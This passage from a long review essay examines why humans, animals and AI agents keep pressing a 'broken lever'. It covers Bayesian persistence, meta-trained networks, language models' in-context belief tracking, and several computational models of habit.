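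Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, analyse a case closer to the lever. Their seller knows that one of two demand models is true. In one example, the chance of a sale at price p is 1.4 − 0.9p under the first model and 0.8 − 0.3p under the second. At a price of 1 both models give 0.5, so neither a sale nor a refusal changes the seller's belief. If the seller thinks the second model is twice as likely as the first, a price of 1 also maximises the expected revenue from the next customer. A seller who considers only the next customer will then charge 1 for ever, earning 0.5 per customer on average. The best price would be 0.78 under the first model, earning 0.544, or 1.33 under the second, earning 0.533.

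Acting on the lever corresponds to charging this uninformative price. Harrison and colleagues show that a seller who keeps a minimum distance from such prices learns the truth exponentially fast. They also describe two modified policies whose expected loss, compared with a fully informed seller, stays below a fixed limit however many customers arrive. The equivalent for the lever would be to schedule some pauses in advance. Whether these are worthwhile depends on how much weight the agent gives to future rewards. An agent that discounts rewards by a factor of 0.998 per step has an effective horizon of about 500 steps. With the original figures, it should never pause, even though there is a 10% chance that all its future actions will achieve nothing.

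### People who rarely pause

People trying to obtain a reward often act so consistently that they get little evidence about what would happen if they didn't act. In the experiment reported in *Illusion of Control*, outcomes came regardless of what people did. Participants asked to obtain the outcome responded at almost every opportunity and came to believe strongly that they controlled it. Others, asked to find out how much control they had, responded about half the time and correctly judged that they had none.

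*Illusions of causality* (Matute, Blanco and colleagues, 2015) reviews similar results from experiments in which people decide whether to give a useless drug to fictitious patients. When the drug had side effects, people gave it less often and were less inclined to believe it worked. In another experiment, some people made the decisions while others watched the same sequence of treatments and recoveries. Both groups formed similar illusions, so the illusion seems to come more from the evidence people see than from their personal involvement.

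A shortage of evidence explains only part of these illusions. Suppose 80% of patients recover with or without the drug, and someone treats 40 of 50 patients. If 32 of the treated patients and 8 of the others recover, an observer who initially considers every recovery rate equally likely will estimate the rates at 0.79 with the drug and 0.75 without it, which is a very small illusion. A larger one would require either a prior belief in the drug or a different kind of learning. Matute and colleagues simulated the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which adjusts the strength of associations in proportion to prediction errors. The rule also overestimated the drug's effect when treatments and recoveries were both frequent, although the error disappeared after enough trials.

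Beliefs about control can in turn affect persistence. In *Inducing illusory control ensures persistence when rewards fade*, researchers made people feel more in control of a light bulb by having it light up more often. People who felt more in control persisted longer when rewards diminished. This suggests that the correlation Molinero and colleagues found between persisting and believing that the action works arises at least partly because belief affects persistence, though frequent success could also encourage persistence in other ways.

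### How laboratory tasks reveal or hide free rewards

The design of a degradation task determines how easily participants can discover that rewards no longer depend on their actions. In *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation*, Vaghi, Cardinal and colleagues (2019) developed a task that several later studies adapted. Participants could press a key whenever they liked during two-minute blocks. They were not told that each block was divided into 120 one-second intervals, each of which could end in a reward. In the first block, an interval ended in a reward with probability 0.6 if the participant had pressed the key during it, and never otherwise. In the second, the probability was 0.6 whether or not they had pressed.

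Healthy participants had pressed in only 51% of the intervals in the first block. If they continued at that rate, they would receive their first free reward after an average of 3.4 seconds. They had plenty of evidence that rewards came without pressing, and their rate of pressing fell to 26%. The pauses between their presses may not have been deliberate tests, since participants didn't know about the intervals and might have been pressing at a comfortable pace.

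In the experiments by Molinero and colleagues, participants pressed in about 90% of the intervals before the change. After the change, an interval without a press was rewarded with probability 0.9, so someone who kept pressing at that rate would wait about 11 seconds on average for the first reward without pressing. Someone who pressed in 99% of the intervals would have a one in three chance of getting no such reward in the whole block. People like this may explain why the experienced contingencies varied so much. In the second experiment, the programmed ΔP was −0.3, but the average experienced values were −0.15 and −0.08, with standard deviations of about 0.5.

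Gallistel describes a related problem with variable-interval schedules, in which a reward becomes available after an unpredictable wait and the next press collects it. Gallistel finds that at very high rates of pressing, changes in the rate have little effect on the time between rewards, which depends almost entirely on the schedule. An agent that presses fast can therefore hardly tell whether the rewards still depend on its presses or come free, unless it takes a long break.

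Delays between actions and outcomes make short pauses harder to interpret. In the vending-machine task used by Morris and colleagues, an earned snack appeared up to a second after the tilt that produced it, while free snacks came only after a full second without any tilt. A participant who thought a tilt might take two seconds to work could easily have mistaken a free snack for an earned one. To rule this out, a participant has to pause for longer than the longest plausible delay. Tilting the machine the other way did not count as a pause and never produced the free snack, so a participant who only switched between the two sides would have seen each snack follow only its own action.

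Instructions can provide much of the information that a test would. When Morris and colleagues announced the malfunction, they added that the machine sometimes released one of the two snacks at random. Before seeing any evidence, a participant should therefore have assigned a probability of about 50% to a given link being degraded. For a single lever with the same reward probabilities, where each press subtracts 0.02 from the total reward, this reduces the number of steps needed to make a pause worthwhile from 400 to 41. The blocks lasted 60 seconds, so the announcement could determine whether a test was worthwhile. Every participant received at least five free snacks, and the two groups spent similar amounts of time waiting. A lack of free snacks is therefore unlikely to explain why participants with schizophrenia failed to prefer the action that still mattered.

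Molinero and colleagues told people that rewards could come without a response, and reminded them in later sessions, but did not say when the contingency would change. In *Reduced Glutamate Turnover in the Putamen Is Linked With Automatic Habits*, Ersche, Lim and colleagues (2021) gave participants less information. They told them that pressing a button would sometimes win money and sometimes do nothing, but not what would happen if they didn't press. Pressing also filled a vase on the screen with flowers, so it always had a visible effect, even when it no longer affected the money.

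### Reading insensitivity as habit

Ersche and colleagues compared 48 men with cocaine use disorder and 42 without. When free rewards became as frequent as earned ones, the control group pressed less but the patients did not, and the researchers took this as evidence of stronger habits. But the patients still believed that pressing won money. Across participants, the correlation between this belief and the rate of pressing was 0.51. Ersche and colleagues themselves write that the patients seemed to be following their beliefs about cause and effect, which is what a goal-directed person would do.

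Even people who notice the degradation may have no reason to stop. In the task developed by Vaghi and colleagues, pressing cost no money, so in blocks where ΔP was zero, every rate of pressing earned the same on average. All 27 healthy participants recognised that pressing made no difference in these blocks, but four said they pressed occasionally to check whether this had changed.

The usual score makes this problem worse. Researchers divide the number of responses in the intact block by the total in the intact and degraded blocks, and treat 0.5 or less as a sign of habit. If free rewards arrive with probability 0.3 and earned ones with probability 0.6, a participant who presses in every interval of both blocks earns as much as possible but scores 0.5, which counts as a sign of habit.

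Insensitivity to degradation is therefore evidence of habit only if the person paused enough to detect the change and could gain by responding less. Researchers can check the first condition by calculating what an ideal observer would have believed given each participant's record of presses, pauses and rewards. They can meet the second by charging for each response or, like Molinero and colleagues, by making waiting more rewarding than acting.

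Lack of evidence does not, however, rule out habit. Constant responding can protect a false belief. If the sight of the key triggers a press every second, the belief may result from the habit, and asking people what they believe would not reveal this. Nebe and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that unexpected free rewards may be conspicuous enough to make people think about what they are doing, which would hide a habit that normally controls their behaviour. The more serious problem for a given participant depends largely on how often that participant pauses, so an average across participants can hide both.

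## Where a meta-trained agent gets its prior

The designer of a meta-trained agent can set the hazard rate that the agent expects by choosing its training tasks, whereas nobody can look up the rate that a rat or a person expects of a lever. A meta-trained agent trains on many tasks and then adapts to a new one through its memory alone, while its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed.

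A meta-trained agent is often a recurrent neural network. At each step it takes in the latest observation and its previous memory state, and computes an action and a new memory state. Anything it learns about a particular lever has to be stored in that memory state.

### Training on many levers

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, set out the training as a loop. For levers it would run like this:

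1. Draw a lever at random from the training distribution.
2. Reset the network's memory to a fixed starting state.
3. Let the network use the lever for one episode. At each step it receives its last action and the resulting reward, updates its memory and either presses or does not. Its weights don't change.
4. After a batch of episodes, adjust the weights slightly so that the network earns more on average.
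5. Go back to step 1.

They argue that the best possible result of this training is the Bayes-optimal policy, with the training distribution as its prior. The network never observes which lever it has drawn. If two levers have produced the same history so far, the network is in the same memory state for both and acts the same way. Training can therefore only fit its action to the whole group of levers that produce that history, and Bayes' rule gives the proportion of each kind of lever in that group.

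Suppose the training levers have the worked model's payoff rate of 0.1 and hazard of 0.01, and 100,000 of them have just paid. If the network presses each one 22 more times, about 16,340 will pay nothing. Of these, about 7,890 still work and 8,450 have broken. The two groups look the same to the network, so training favours whatever action does best when the lever is broken with probability 52%. Bayes' rule gives the same figure, but training doesn't require calculating it because random sampling produces the right proportions.

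For a network that only predicts, the argument is a short piece of algebra. Let θ stand for the hidden facts about a task, x for a sequence of observations, and π(x) for the probability that the network assigns to that sequence. The usual penalty is −log π(x), and its average over training is

−Σ P(x) log π(x), where P(x) = Σ P(θ) P(x | θ)

The first sum runs over sequences and the second over tasks. The average is lowest when π equals P, which is what a Bayesian with the prior P(θ) would predict. An agent that acts has to maximise its return instead, so its optimum is the policy with the highest expected return after every history that can occur.

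The training distribution determines the agent's prior, but the training objective determines how the agent acts on it. Ortega and colleagues also describe training a network to imitate experts who know the hidden facts. Such an expert presses a lever only if it works. A network that imitates the expert learns to press with a probability equal to its belief that the lever works, which is Thompson sampling. After 10 failures on the levers above, it would skip about one press in six, while an agent trained to maximize return would still press every time. After 53 failures, when the return-trained agent has stopped, the imitator would still press about 2% of the time.

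### The 2020 test

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested whether real networks reach this optimum. They used ten prediction tasks, such as forecasting the flips of a coin with unknown bias, and four bandit tasks, in which the network chose between two arms with unknown payoffs. All the tasks were simple enough to have known solutions, and each episode lasted 20 steps. They trained ten LSTMs on each task. An LSTM is a recurrent network whose memory cells can hold information over many steps.

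The trained networks behaved almost identically to the optimal agents. The training runs differed at first but converged on the same behaviour, and the match persisted when the researchers extended the episodes to 30 steps. (For the bandits, they compared the networks with Gittins' index rule, which is exactly optimal only in games without a fixed end.)

Similar behaviour can come from different computations, so Mikulik and colleagues also compared the agents as state machines. A state machine has internal states, a rule for changing state after each input, and a rule for producing an output. One machine simulates another if every state of the second has a counterpart in the first, with matching transitions and outputs. For the coin, the optimal predictor's state consists of two counts, the number of heads and the number of tails.

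The researchers trained a separate network to translate the states of one agent into those of the other, then measured how far the translated states were from the real ones and how much the outputs differed. The optimal agent simulated the trained networks very well. In the other direction, the outputs often matched less closely, probably because the networks retain more information than they need. The sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the optimal predictor the same counts, but they may leave the network in two different states, in which case the predictor's single state has no unique counterpart in the network.

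In the bandit tasks, translating an untrained network's states into those of the optimal agent gave errors about as low as after training. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that a large random network sends almost every history to a different state, so its memory amounts to a full record of the episode. A good enough translation could then recover the optimal agent's state from that record, even though the untrained network doesn't use the record. Being able to read a belief out of a network is therefore weak evidence that the network acts on that belief.

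The 2020 result shows that training can install a prior accurately, but its biggest limitation for broken levers is that the tasks never changed within an episode. A network that is optimal for such tasks should treat each arm's payoff rate as constant, like the agent with fixed beliefs, and so give no probability to a break. Suppose it starts out considering every payoff rate equally likely, and an arm pays on the first ten pulls and then breaks. After ten failures in a row, this network would still give the next pull a 50% chance (11/22) of paying. An agent that expected arms to break with a hazard of 0.01 would be about 80% sure of a break after only three failures.

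### How the training hazard sets the stopping point

If every training lever has a known payoff rate of 0.1 and never breaks, the agent's hazard is zero. Each press is worth 0.08 however many failures have come before, so the optimal agent has no reason ever to stop. Training on levers that can break gives it one. The table applies the worked model to agents trained with different hazards, and shows what each should earn from a lever that has just paid:

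| Hazard in training | Failures before stopping | Return if the true hazard is 0.01 | Return if the true hazard is 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 53 | 6.86 | 58.1 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 6.08 | 77.9 |
| 0 | never stops | loses without limit | loses without limit |

At the same broken lever, one of the first two agents would press almost twice as often as the other. The difference comes entirely from their training, because rewards are worth the same to both and both have had the same failures.

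Overestimating how often levers break loses more return than underestimating it. The agent that expects breaks to be rare loses 11% of the achievable return when they are common, because it wastes up to 47 extra presses on the broken lever. The agent that expects frequent breaks loses 25% when they are rare, because it abandons about a quarter of its levers while they still work, and it gives up a lot of return if a lever would have lasted another thousand presses. A designer who thinks these two hazard values are equally likely should therefore prefer the more persistent agent.

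The row for zero hazard describes the theoretical optimum, and a real network may not follow it. If a lever never breaks and rewards one press in ten, about one reward in 38,000 is followed by at least 100 failures in a row, and one in 1.4 billion by at least 200. Mikulik and colleagues trained their bandit agents for 100 million steps, and a run of 200 failures would most likely never occur in that many presses. The network's behaviour after such a run would depend on how it generalises from shorter ones, so whether it stopped or kept pressing would be weak evidence about its prior.

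If the training levers always deliver a reward, Bayes' rule gives no posterior after a failure, because the joint probability of a failure with either state, "intact" or "broken", is zero. An agent can therefore respond to a failure in any way and still be optimal on the training levers.

### When persistence is not optimal even for training

A network that keeps pressing a broken lever may be optimal both for its training and for the world in which it now acts. In that case, breaks are as rare as they were in training, and the observer happened to see one. The network may instead be optimal only for its training, like the agent in the table that trained with a hazard of 0.001 and now faces 0.01. Such an agent reasons correctly from a wrong prior. A third possibility is that the network never reached the optimum even for its training levers, so its persistence needs another explanation.

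One such explanation is too little memory. Mikulik and colleagues tested networks without recurrent memory that saw only a window of recent steps. Short windows badly reduced performance. Widening the window to the length of the episode brought performance almost up to that of the LSTMs in some tasks, but in others it levelled off at a lower level.

In the lever example, a memory limit can distort how long an agent persists. Suppose the hazard is 0.01 and the agent can see only its last 20 presses. It can't distinguish 20 failures from 50, so a fixed rule has to stop after at most 20 failures or never. Stopping after 20 earns 3.47, about half of the 6.86 available to an agent with full memory. The agent can earn 5.70 by stopping at random, with a probability of about 2% before each press once its window contains only failures. On a broken lever, this agent would make 64 presses on average,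 and more than 150 in about one case in twenty. An observer who didn't know about the memory limit might mistake this behavior for erratic habit.

Training may also end before the network has found the best policy, even if the network is large enough to represent it. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) gives an example, an "oracle bandit" with eleven arms. One of the first ten pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh pays at most 1, but the amount reveals which arm pays 5. A standard recurrent network learned to try the eleventh arm first but failed to use the information consistently. A second network had the same architecture for memory and action, plus components that trained the memory to predict the next observation and reward. It found the optimal policy. The standard network's failure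 therefore seems to come from how it learned rather than from a lack of capacity.

A network's updates may also be inaccurate for combinations of memory state and input that did not occur in training, Ortega and colleagues warn, especially when a sequence is longer than any training episode. For example, an agent trained in 20-step episodes was never trained on what to do after 53 failures.

### Networks in changing environments

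Later experiments added the hidden changes that the 2020 tasks lacked. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, trained networks to predict sequences of 256 zeros and ones. The probability of a one stayed constant for a while and then jumped to a new value without any signal. The networks included several types of recurrent network as well as transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to combine information from earlier in the sequence.

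The researchers drew the jumps from distributions for which an exact Bayesian predictor exists. One of them places a jump at the midpoint of the sequence with probability 1/2, then repeats the procedure within each half. Almost all types of network came close to the exact predictor in their best training runs, though simple recurrent networks did slightly worse on the midpoint distribution. When the jumps came at regular intervals, the networks learned to predict them. A network trained on levers that always break after 50 presses should likewise stop after the 50th press, without waiting for a failure.

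They also tested the networks on jumps from a different distribution. Networks trained on the prior of LIN, an exact predictor, made errors about as large as LIN's. This is good evidence that the training distribution acts as a prior, because the networks had acquired the Bayesian method's weaknesses as well as its strengths. On sequences of up to 4,096 steps, all the networks fell further behind the exact predictor, though the LSTMs declined the least.

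These networks only made predictions, which did not affect the evidence they received. Kuo and colleagues tested networks that had to act. In their "dynamic bandits", each of two arms switches at random between two payoff rates, much like a lever that breaks and repairs itself. Both the standard network and the one with predictive components came close to the optimal return in all three versions of the task.

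The difference was larger in a task with two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a treasure. Opening the tiger's door subtracts 100 and opening the treasure's adds 10. Before choosing, the agent can listen for the tiger, which subtracts 1, but what it hears may be wrong. Both networks mastered the easier versions. When the tiger moved about and listening was least reliable, only the predictive network approached the optimum. The researchers also moved networks from a task with a listening accuracy of 0.7 to one with 0.8. The predictive network averaged −15.9 and the standard one −25.6, although the standard network may have done worse only because it had not mastered the harder task.

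Kuo and colleagues repeated the state-machine comparison on all these tasks. The standard networks' memory again contained more information than the optimal belief state, even where their returns were close to optimal. The predictive network was trained to forecast what would come next, and a narrow layer in it matched the optimal belief state most closely. Learning to predict well apparently encourages a network to keep a compact belief, whereas a network can often earn high returns while storing the evidence in some other form.

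A near-optimal return is also weak evidence of when an agent gives up. In the worked model with a payoff rate of 0.1 and a hazard of 0.01, any agent that stops after 40 to 75 failures earns within 5% of the optimum. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys agents that adapt through the history in their input while their weights stay fixed, and makes a related criticism of the field. Many evaluations report average improvement or success on new tasks, which does not show whether an agent recovers after a change or keeps trusting outdated evidence. Run and Ding recommend measuring recovery after each change, and varying how often changes happen and how easily the agent can observe them.

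Research on network architectures bears on whether a network could carry out the optimal updates. *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that a transformer can match the best possible rate of loss in bandits whose payoffs change, by forgetting old data or restarting. The proof concerns the worst case over a class of environments, whereas a Bayes-optimal agent does best on average over its prior. It also does not show how reliably ordinary training would find such a network.

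*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) reports that small transformers tracked changing hidden states to within about a thousandth of a bit of the exact answer, while LSTMs could only accumulate evidence about things that stay the same. This seems to conflict with the results of Genewein and colleagues, whose LSTMs coped well with hidden jumps. The tasks differed, so LSTMs may handle some kinds of change and not others.

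A single-layer transformer has a more specific limitation. According to *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), its attention computes a separate contribution from each past observation, shrinks each contribution over time, and adds them together. Exact Bayesian updating is not a sum of this kind. If a lever can break and be repaired, a reward proves that it works now, whatever happened before, but in the sum, earlier failures would still count against it.

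The 2020 result therefore also holds for hidden changes, at least with small networks and tasks that have known solutions. Networks trained on such tasks usually come close to Bayes-optimal predictions and returns, but training can produce worse solutions, as it did on the harder tasks of Kuo and colleagues. None of these experiments varied the hazard of a silent break and measured how long the agents persisted, so the stopping points in the table are still untested predictions.

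### Language models

Language models train mostly on text, and nobody can write down the distribution of hidden changes in it. Ortega and colleagues explain how a model could still acquire a prior from such data. A network with limited memory that trains on one endless stream must keep returning to some memory state. The stretches between these returns work like separate training episodes, although no designer chose them. Since nobody can calculate the optimal policy for this training, researchers test whether a model's predictions match Bayesian inference about a process shown in its prompt.

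*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight language models on strings of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves between hidden states and emits symbols as it goes, and a lever that breaks and recovers is a simple example. The language models' predictions kept improving for the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters.

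The researchers then tried to recover the exact Bayesian belief from the models' internal activations with a linear formula. At the best layer, the formula explained between 83% and 99% of the variation in the belief. It explained almost none when they shuffled the beliefs, so the fit did not result simply from having thousands of activations. Some of the fit was still generic, because activations from strings with little or no memory of the past also gave surprisingly good fits for most of the processes.

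These models also seem to use the information, unlike the untrained networks of 2020. When Balcells and colleagues replaced the belief in the activations with a different one over the last ten letters, the predictions moved towards what the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief had no such effect. However, the intervention also changed the activations' information about the next letter, so it doesn't prove that the models use the rest of the belief.

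The models' predictions were less accurate than their activations would have allowed. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, typically predicted about as well as a method that looks only at the last three to five letters. A belief may therefore be present inside a model but only partly affect its output.

Other experiments measure how fast models revise their predictions. In *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025) showed small models 100 observations, such as rolls of a loaded die, and changed the process without warning at the 51st. They compared the models' predictions with those of a filter that discounts old evidence by raising its belief to a power γ at each step, as Prat-Carrabin and colleagues derived for people. With γ = 1, the filter does not discount old evidence. The best-fitting γ was below 1 for every model, and lower for models trained to follow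 instructions than for their base versions.

Zhang and colleagues' results don't establish their conclusion that language models are not ideal Bayesian observers. A filter with γ = 1 assumes that the die never changes, and a Bayesian who expected changes would also give less weight to old rolls. As in the experiments on people, the fit cannot separate an expectation of change from forgetting.

Models depart more clearly from Bayesian updating when the hidden fact can't change. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed 100 flips of a coin, one at a time, to seven models with between 3 and 70 billion parameters. Compared with a Bayesian who starts by treating every bias as equally likely, the smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger ones frequently went too far towards 0 or 100%. Forgetting old flips would make predictions more variable, but it would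 not push them beyond the coin's true bias on average, so it doesn't explain the larger models' errors. If the same errors carried over to levers, the smaller models would be too slow to conclude from a run of failures that the payoff rate was low, and the larger ones would be too quick.

Another test is whether an agent responds correctly to the order of evidence. Order matters to a Bayesian pulling a lever, because a reward followed by a failure could mean that the lever broke in between. In a criminal trial, the defendant's guilt doesn't change while the jury listens, so the same evidence should lead to the same verdict in any order. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports that language models came close to Bayesian updating in simulated trials, but their verdicts depended on whether the strong evidence came first, even when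 the prompt told them to update like a Bayesian.

Samanta and colleagues also found that larger models were better at working out hidden facts, such as a film viewer's tastes, but did not reliably turn this into better predictions of the viewer's ratings. This result and the gap that Balcells and colleagues found between activations and outputs suggest that a language-model agent might keep calling a broken tool even though its activations already encode the change. The Bayesian account of persistence leaves out this possibility.

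## Habit and other persistence without inference

An agent can keep pressing a broken lever after inferring that it has broken, or without making any inference at all. Researchers have traced such pressing to several mechanisms and called all of them habit. The agent may store a value for pressing that changes slowly, repeat its past choices regardless of their outcomes, keep to a simple policy because a complex one takes more resources, or rely on correlations that its own behaviour created. All four can produce the same record of presses, but they differ in what would make the pressing stop.

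### Stored values and repeated choices

A stored value is a single number for how well an action has paid. After each press, the agent moves it a little towards the latest reward:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

Here α is the learning rate. The number doesn't record what the press produces, so the agent can't correct it by reasoning and has to press and be disappointed. Suppose the value matches the lever's payoff rate when the lever breaks, and the agent stops once it has fallen to the worked model's cost of 0.02 per press:

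| Agent | Failures before stopping, p = 0.9 | Failures before stopping, p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Far-sighted Bayesian, h = 0.01 | 6 | 53 |
| Stored value, α = 0.1 | 37 | 16 |
| Stored value, α = 0.01 | 379 | 161 |

The Bayesian agent gives up the reliable lever sooner than the unreliable one. The agent with a stored value gives up the reliable lever later, because that lever's value starts higher and takes longer to fall. Most animals persist longer after unreliable rewards, so a slowly changing stored value can't fully explain their persistence.

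A second mechanism doesn't use values. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* describes the traditional view that repetition links a stimulus to a response until the stimulus alone can trigger the response, which psychologists call direct cuing. In a minimal model, each press moves a habit strength H a fixed fraction of the way towards 1. Reward doesn't appear in this rule, so an unrewarded press strengthens the habit as much as a rewarded one, and the habit would never end unless something else opposed it.

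Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues (2024), in *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*, model this opposition as a race between responses. The preference for each response builds up over time until one reaches a threshold. Habit gives the usual response a head start, and what the agent knows about outcomes determines how fast each preference grows.

A simplified version shows how an agent can keep pressing a lever it knows is broken. A single preference moves one step at a time between 0, where the agent rests, and 10, where it presses. Because the agent knows the lever is broken, 60% of the steps go towards resting. If the preference starts at 5, the agent presses 12% of the time. If habit has moved the start to 9, the agent presses 66% of the time. The average decision also shortens from 19 steps to 12, which leaves less time for the knowledge to affect the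 outcome.

*Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* reports a repetition bias in people that did not depend directly on past rewards and that reduced goal-directed control as repetitions accumulated. Nebe and colleagues found that frequent choice strengthens habit, but that this form of habit had little relation to value-based measures of habit. Someone prone to one form may therefore not be prone to the other.

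Researchers also disagree about which past choices matter. *The Law of Recency* proposes that a stimulus brings back the last response the person made to it. On this account, a single pause after 1,000 presses could break the habit, because the lever would then bring the pause to mind. If the overall frequency of past responses matters instead, one pause should make almost no difference.

### A policy kept simple

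*A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* introduced a model in which habit results from a preference for simple policies. The published version is *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues, 2024). The minimum description length principle favours the shortest combined description of a model and the data's departures from it, where the data here are the agent's own behaviour.

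The agent has two recurrent networks with the same inputs. A control policy chooses the actions, and a default policy learns to imitate it. Random noise on the default network's connections limits how much detail it can store. The agent maximises

expected reward − λ × (complexity of the default policy + divergence of the control policy from the default)

where λ sets the weight of the two penalties. The divergence term measures how much extra information it takes to describe what the control policy does, given the default.

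In the first phase of the lever task in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, which lasted between 100 and 2,000 trials, pressing gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and the alternative, "leisure", always gave 0.1. For the next 750 trials, pressing gave no reward. In the "degradation" version, which is extinction in this report's terms, leisure still gave 0.1. In the omission version, leisure gave 0.1 or 1.1 with equal probability. The researchers then measured how likely the agent was to press at the end.

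In the degradation version, the agent persisted more the longer it had trained. Removing the default policy weakened this effect. Moskovitz and colleagues explain that the control policy adapts quickly at first, but with longer training the default policy also comes to favour pressing, and the divergence penalty then holds the control policy back.

The size of the penalty shows how strong this can be. With its weight at 0.1, as in the simulation, the best control policy for a single trial multiplies the default's odds of pressing by

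e^((reward for pressing − reward for leisure) / 0.1)

In the degradation version, the exponent is −0.1/0.1 = −1. In the omission version, leisure pays 0.6 on average, so the exponent is −6. The table shows how often the control policy should then press:

| Default policy presses | Control policy, degradation | Control policy, omission |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 77% | 2% |
| 99% | 97% | 20% |
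| 99.9% | 99.7% | 71% |

The default keeps imitating the control policy, so the odds of acting fall by the same factor again each time the default catches up. If the probability of acting starts at 99%, it takes about five rounds to fall below 50% in the degradation version and only one in the omission version. After overtraining, a useless action should therefore persist much longer than a harmful one.

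This agent could correctly estimate that pressing the lever yields no reward and leisure yields 0.1, and still press. Switching entirely to leisure would gain 0.1 per trial but, with a default of pressing 99% of the time, incur a divergence penalty of 0.46.

The effect of longer training is weak evidence for this mechanism, because an agent that learns the hazard rate would also show it. The effect of removing the default policy is more specific evidence. The model also reproduces a second sign of habit, the tendency to repeat choices regardless of reward. Rats showed this tendency in a task where the payoff rates of two options drifted, and so did the two-network agent, but an agent trained only to maximise reward did not.

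*A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* argues that a simple default is worth having because it helps with new tasks. In one simulation, an agent with a complexity penalty learned to reach a set of goals in a grid of four rooms. When it then had to reach goals in new places, it found the shortest paths sooner than an agent without the penalty. The paper acknowledges that extinction after long training is an "adversarial" case, in which a tendency that helps on average does harm.

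### Correlations that an agent creates for itself

An agent can also form a habit by ignoring information that its own behaviour has made redundant. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this policy confounding in *Bad Habits*. In one of their grid worlds, an agent has to fetch a key at one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. During training, it always starts near the key. Once it has learned the best route, it always has the key by the time it gets near the door, so it can ignore whether it has the key and choose its actions by location alone.

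The researchers then started agents near the door, without the key. Agents that had learned only from their current policy's experience did progressively worse in this test after they settled on a route. Agents that also learned from a large store of older experience kept doing well, because the store included trips on which they had reached the door without the key.

Formally, a policy confounds an agent's summary of its situation if the summary predicts different things depending on how the agent got there. If the agent walks to the last cell by its usual route, moving on to the door brings a reward of 1. If somebody places it in that cell, the reward may be 1 or 0. (Goal misgeneralisation can look similar, but there the designers of the training environment put in the misleading correlation.)

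Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, traces part of the problem to the training signal. In this version the agent can see whether it has the key. Moving towards the door from the last cell has an expected return of 1 with the key and 0 without. If training strengthens each action in proportion to its return, the agent learns nothing from arriving without the key. Many algorithms instead use the advantage, the action's return minus the average return for the situation as the agent represents it.

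Suppose the agent represents only its location and chooses the best action 90% of the time. It then has the key on about 999 of every 1,000 visits to the last cell. The advantage of moving towards the door is 0.006 with the key and −0.994 without it. Each mistaken move without the key therefore counts more than 160 times as much as a successful one, which pushes the agent to attend to the key.

Agents trained on advantages did well in the test, while agents trained on raw returns did badly. Rescaling the advantages within each batch of training data, as many implementations do, removed the benefit. Suau suggests that this rescaling is why the standard algorithm failed in the earlier experiments. All these results come from three simple grid worlds designed to expose the problem, and Suau draws no conclusions about more complex tasks.

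The lever equivalent would be an agent that always switches on the power before it walks to the lever, and so learns to ignore the lamp that shows whether the power is on. If someone puts it in front of an unpowered lever, it will press. Unlike the agent in the main argument, it could see from the lamp that the lever doesn't work. But it doesn't act against its own estimate either, since it expects a pellet. That expectation is wrong here, though it was accurate in every situation that its trained policy led to.

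### Acting against one's own estimate

The clearest mark of habit is that an agent takes an action it estimates to be useless. A false belief or a strong prior can't explain this. It seemed to happen in Vaghi and colleagues' study of people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who often recognise that their compulsions are excessive. The researchers compared 27 patients with 27 healthy participants. After each block, everyone rated the effect of pressing a key from −100 (always prevented the reward) to 100 (always caused it).

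The two groups differed reliably in their behaviour but not in their ratings. When pressing earned a reward with probability 0.6 and waiting with probability 0.3, patients pressed in 53% of the one-second intervals and healthy participants in 38%. Participants counted as habitual if they pressed no less in this block than in one where waiting earned nothing, as 12 of the 27 patients and only 2 of the healthy participants did.

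These counts are poor evidence of habit, though, because constant pressing was still the best strategy. The blocks in which pressing made no difference are more informative. The 22 patients whose answers were available recognised this, as did the healthy participants. Ten of those patients said they had kept pressing, compared with one healthy participant. Only three patients said they had mostly not pressed, compared with 17 healthy participants, who made up most of their group.

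Only about two patients mentioned habit as a reason for pressing, and another found pressing less boring than waiting. Three said they were checking whether the rewards had changed, and three more pressed "just in case" the rewards stopped. Those six were acting on a possible change they could not see, so a judgment that an action is useless has to include the value of what the action may reveal.

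Vaghi and colleagues also included blocks in which pressing reduced the chance of a reward. If a strong habit had overridden the patients' knowledge, they should have pressed too much there as well, but they did not. When waiting earned a reward with probability 0.6 and pressing earned nothing, patients pressed in 21% of intervals and healthy participants in 20%. The study therefore shows that people's actions can fail to match their knowledge when the action is harmless, but not that people will knowingly give up rewards to continue it.

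Something similar happens in language models. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had Gemma2 27B, an open-weight Google model, choose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. They told the model to use a standard algorithm that adds a bonus for uncertainty to each option's estimated payoff and picks the highest total. The model identified the right option in 87% of its written calculations. After these correct calculations, it chose that option only 21% of the time and chose the best of the options it had already tried 58% of the time.

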